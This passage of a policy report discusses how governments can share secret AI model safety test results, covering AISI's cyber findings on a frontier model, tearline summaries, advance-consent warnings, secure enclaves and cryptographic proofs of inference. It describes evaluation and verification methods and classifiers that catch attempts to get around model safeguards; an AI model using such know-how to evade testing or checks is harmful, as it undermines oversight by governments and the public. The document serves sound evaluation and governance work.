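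Other governments seem to have relied on the developer. New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, refers to Anthropic's own report in its public advice on Mythos and similar models, *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*. The advice doesn't mention AISI, although New Zealand and Britain both belong to the Five Eyes. The agency may have had British information that it could not cite.

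The clearest use of AISI's findings was in Britain. On 15 April, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, two ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They cited AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable of cyberattacks than any model AISI had assessed before, and asked companies to discuss the risk at their next board meeting. They presented AISI as a source of independent verification for the British government. Any foreign government could also read the letter and give its own companies the same advice.

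There is no public record of a government acting on another's confidential test of an AI model. Britain's response to the encryption weaknesses is similar, but AI companies, not government testers, had found those weaknesses. Unreported cases may exist, because governments have little reason to announce that they acted on an ally's secret.

### The cost of depending on a partner

Relying on another government's tests saves more in skilled work than in computing costs. For example, AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its cyber tasks to estimate how hard they are. A partner that uses AISI's results doesn't have to recruit such experts or build its own simulated networks, and developers save time as well.

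The saving lasts only as long as the partner keeps sharing. A government that relies on an ally's tests may not notice when results are missing, because the ally's silence can mean that the model is safe, that nobody tested it or that the result is secret. Britain's loss of early access in autumn 2026 shows that even a willing partner may suddenly have nothing to report. To reduce this danger, an institute could promise to tell its partners which models it has tested, even when it can't share the results.

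Taking part in joint tests doesn't necessarily make a country able to test models independently, since only three members ran the models in the cyber part of the third exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) records separately who designed each of the network's exercises and who had the means to run models. A country that neither designs exercises nor has the means to run models can help interpret a result, but cannot produce one if its partners stop testing.

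Partners can also miss the same dangers. Suppose that two institutes each miss one danger in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only one danger in 25. If one relies on the other's results, or both use the same flawed test, they will both miss one in five. Using common methods makes results easier to compare, but it can also lead institutes to make the same mistakes. Institutes could agree on how to report results while continuing to write some of their own test questions.

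A government can rely on a partner for most tests and still check a few. Once a model is released, Japan could repeat a small part of AISI's work on the public version and compare the results. The comparison would come too late to affect that release, but after several models Japan would know how much to trust AISI's next warning. Japan would also keep a team that can test models, which it would need if Britain stopped sharing.

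## Can findings be shared without handing over the secret?

A government can often help a partner without giving it the whole finding. It can write a short version for wider release, or run the partner's own test and send back only the result. Newer methods use special hardware to let a partner test a model without seeing it, or use mathematics to show that a particular model gave a particular answer. The British and Singaporean institutes have each taken part in a hardware trial, though neither trial used an unreleased model. Most of these methods need the developer's cooperation, and none works if a government forbids the exchange.

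### Methods that need only people and paperwork

| Method | What goes in | What the partner learns | What it must still trust | Have AI institutes tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for wider release | The secret report | The conclusion without the evidence | The author's judgement | Yes, in published summaries |
| Advance consent | A warning that the developer approved before testing | The warning | That the host applied the agreed conditions | Not in any published agreement |
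| One report to several governments | The developer's own findings | The same as every other recipient | The developer | Partly, with Britain and the United States |
| Secondment | A member of the partner's staff | What the secondee may take home | The secondee, and the host's choice of what to show | Planned |
| Sending a test | The partner's questions | The result | That the host ran the test properly | Yes, on public models |

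Intelligence agencies often write two versions of a report. The full one stays secret, while a shorter one, called a tearline, gives the substance without the sources and methods. AISI could do the same. It could keep transcripts and settings in the full report and describe the model's ability and some suggested precautions in the tearline. Developers already publish such summaries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's promise that, when it deploys a model, it will publish summaries of its reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, without sensitive details. Deployment is too late for an early warning, but governments could exchange similar summaries sooner.

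Even a very short summary can reveal more than its author intended. Suppose AISI won't disclose how many of the 32 steps of its simulated attack a model completed, but will answer yes or no when a partner asks whether the model completed at least a certain number. There are 33 possible scores, from 0 to 32, and each answer can rule out about half of those remaining, so the partner can find the exact score with at most six questions. AISI would do better to choose one threshold in advance and give every partner the same answer. It should also be careful about silence, because if it normally sends a reassuring summary of each new model, a missing one suggests that something is wrong.

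If the developer agrees before testing starts that a warning can be sent, the contract must specify the warning's wording, its recipients and the test result that triggers it. A developer is more likely to agree at that stage, when it doesn't yet know whether its model will trigger a warning, than ten days before a launch, after a bad result. The trigger has to be specific, such as three complete attacks in 20 attempts, because with a phrase like "serious danger" AISI and the developer would still have to argue later about which results qualify. But anyone who knows a specific trigger can tell from a warning that the model scored at least that high, so AISI and the developer may want to keep the trigger private. The developer may also insist on a trigger so high that AISI can almost never send a warning.

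A developer can avoid the problem of onward sharing by giving the information to several governments itself. The nearest example, involving two governments, is in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The company gave CAISI and AISI early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", filters that detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Each tested several versions before deployment, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

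The same developer could send a written account of its own tests to ten governments at once. Most of them would have to take its word for the results, and it has an obvious interest in making its product look safe. AISI could help by confirming that its own findings were consistent with the developer's account. This would tell the governments little new about the model, but it would give them more reason to believe the account.

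### Borrowed staff and borrowed tests

A partner government could check a finding without receiving the evidence by seconding a tester. A Canadian tester at AISI could read the transcripts in London and tell the Canadian government only whether the finding was sound, much as visiting foreign scientists have read trade secrets at the FDA.

However, the secondee sees only what the host chooses to show, and will still know it after returning home. The developer's contract may also allow only British staff to have access. Britain has announced possible staff exchanges with the United States and Canada, but neither announcement mentions testing unreleased models together. For Kenya, secondment would also train a tester, if its institute could spare one for several months.

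Alternatively, the partner can send its test to the institute that has access. Japan might want to know whether a new model can attack software that is common in Japan but that AISI has never thought to test. It could send AISI the tasks and receive the number of successes. The network did something similar in its languages exercise. Other members translated prompts, and Singapore ran them and sent back the answers.

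Japan would have to show its questions to AISI, and probably to the developer as well, since the developer can normally read prompts sent to a model on its servers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models examined. Japan should therefore send only questions it could do without if they leaked.

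Japan would also want to know that AISI had run the test properly. It could run the same questions on a public model and ask AISI to do so too. If their scores were far apart, Japan would know the two teams were using different settings, and could ask AISI to correct its settings before relying on the result for the secret model.

### Protected hardware

Software can reduce how much each side has to show the other. OpenMined, an American non-profit, makes one such program, PySyft. The owner of a secret model or dataset keeps it on its own server and publishes a mock version, which has the same format but invented contents. An outsider writes a test using the mock version and submits the code. If the owner approves, the server runs the code on the real model or data and returns only the result. According to NIST, CAISI signed its research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to study such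 methods, including for cases where national security requires secrecy.

With this software alone, the outsider must trust the owner to run the approved code on the real model. A secure enclave, a protected area inside a computer chip, reduces the need for that trust. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements that nobody else can forge. A test then works as follows:

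1. The chip signs a fingerprint of all the software running in the enclave.
2. The developer and the tester each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to.
3. The developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on, and shuts down.

The chip encrypts its memory throughout, so even the company that owns the computer should be unable to read the model or the questions.

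AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined tried this in 2024, using public material in place of their secrets. The model was GPT-2, a small one from 2019, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, of which only 71 seconds went on moving files and computing. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) says running the test took under two hours, so the two accounts may be measuring different things. Neither figure is much guide to how long a real test would take, because this one used only five rows of data.

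*Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) presents a prototype that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1 in protected hardware. The prototype also publishes the signed results in a register, where users can check that the model they are talking to passed. This could help a government that had been warned about one version find out which version its banks were using.

The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. Singapore's AI institute tested it with private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts on subjects including weapons and cyberattacks. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's weights,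 and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) think the method matters most for sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or tests run by government bodies.

The chipmaker NVIDIA says the protection slows computing by less than 5%. The trial's technical report gives no run times to check that figure against, and no scores. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. They also describe several gaps. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it, but it accepted the arrangement anyway. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system to confirm what was in it. The test ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own service verified the chip's signed statement, so the testers relied on Google for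 part of their protection against it.

A tester could reduce that dependence by using another company's cloud and verification service, but would still have to trust the chipmakers. NVIDIA does not claim to stop "sophisticated physical attacks" on the H100, the chip used in both trials, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. A bank might accept that risk, but a government might not if it were protecting weapons-related questions from another state.

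The method is also not ready for a test like AISI's simulated network attack. In both trials, the model ran on a single graphics chip and only answered prompts. The largest models need many chips, and the timing of messages between those chips could leak information about the model. In AISI's test, the model also has to send commands to a network of simulated computers, which would have to be inside the protected system too.

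### Cryptographic proof

Cryptographic proofs don't require anyone to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment, and later attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the answer can check that those weights produced the answer. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", it reveals nothing else about the weights.

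Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve in November. The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, whereas FlashProve takes about nine seconds.

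Other papers published this year trade off speed and secrecy differently. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies, including any random choices the model made, in 41 to 50 times the normal computing time. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) also covers every token of a reply, but for smaller models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) saves time by checking only a sample of the computation, which gives a weaker guarantee.

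| System | Largest model in the tests | Speed of proving | Time to check a proof | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | About 110 tokens a second | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | About 44 tokens a second | 19 seconds | No |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | About 1.4 tokens a second | 1 to 3.7 seconds | Yes |
| Sampling method | Llama 2 (7 billion) | A few thousandths of a second per answer | About a hundredth of a second | No, each check reveals some of them |

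The researchers used different hardware, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. None of the systems could prove AISI's network attack in practice. One attempt can use 100 million tokens, which would take FlashProve ten and a half days on one chip. FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof checks a single token. Sable can handle 16,384 at a time, but Solberg estimates that it would leak a private model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. A 100-million-token attempt, divided into proofs of 4,096 tokens, would need about 24,000 proofs.

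These systems also base their proofs on a simplified copy of the model, because most proofs need exact whole numbers, while models normally calculate with decimals that computers round in slightly different ways. According to Solberg, FlashProve's copy would choose a different next token from the original about 7% to 9% of the time. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that customers don't use the copy, and proposes checking random samples of the real model's calculations instead. But with Song's default settings, a company could get almost half of the computation behind every answer wrong and still pass.

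The bigger problem for sharing among governments is that Japan would need both the question and the answer to check a proof. If the answer is a working cyberattack, Japan would have to receive the transcript that Britain wanted to keep back. The proof keeps the developer's weights secret, but the transcript could still leak and put the public at risk. The proof also doesn't show that AISI's questions were good or that AISI marked the answers correctly.

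Proofs could be more useful for identifying a model's version. Before release, AISI could record the commitment of the version it tested. After release, Kenya could ask the commercial model a harmless question and use the proof to check whether AISI's warning applied to that model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, describes proving which version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers would first have to offer such proofs for their commercial models. Anthropic describes FlashProve as intermediate progress.

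### Hidden tests, bans and refusals

Keeping a test secret makes its mistakes harder to find. In the network's pilot, the institutes found the errors in their arithmetic scores by reading one another's transcripts. In the Google trial, AVERI could read and mark the answers, but Google could not point out badly written questions because it never saw the test. A third government that received only the final score would know even less. The tester could let a trusted institute inspect the questions, or publish old questions after replacing them, but either would give up some secrecy.

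Technical methods also don't help against a legal ban. If the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one from June 2026, the developer would probably switch off an enclave along with everything else. Governments also can't use an enclave to test a model that the developer, at the White House's request, declines to put into it.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about governments that operate AI systems themselves. Of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, 15 rely on technology already in commercial production, but none was adequate against a highly capable state. The technical methods are most useful between parties that want to cooperate but don't trust each other with everything. A developer that refuses to let Japan test its model because it fears a leak might agree if the test ran in an enclave, but an enclave won't help if the developer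 doesn't want Japan to know the result.

### The example case with two methods

Advance consent and sending a test are the most promising methods for now, because neither needs new technology and both can work within ten days.

Suppose the developer agreed before testing that AISI could warn all four partners, after two days' notice, if the model completed the simulated attack at least three times in 20 attempts. It succeeds six times, so eight days before release AISI sends each partner the approved text: "A model due for release soon can complete an attack on a small, undefended company network. Install outstanding security updates now." Because all four receive the same text, they learn nothing more by comparing it. Kenya's network defenders can act on the warning without knowing the model's name. The Commission would need the name to question the developer, so the developer may try to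 keep it out of the warning, though the partners could probably guess it because there are so few leading developers.

Japan then sends 25 tasks to AISI involving software common in Japanese factories. AISI runs them on the new model and on a public model that Japan has already tested. Three days later it returns both sets of results, with the token limit and the state of the safeguards. If the public model's score is close to the one Japan obtained, Japan can take the new model's score seriously and has five days to warn the factories. The developer's advance consent would have to cover this exchange too, since the score is new information about its model.

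Japan would also be taking a risk, because if the model succeeded, AISI would hold transcripts showing how to attack Japanese factories. Japan should therefore use simulated systems that resemble real ones without copying any particular site. Kenya could use the same method at less risk by sending a few dozen harmful requests in Swahili, to test whether the model's safeguards work in a language many Kenyans speak.
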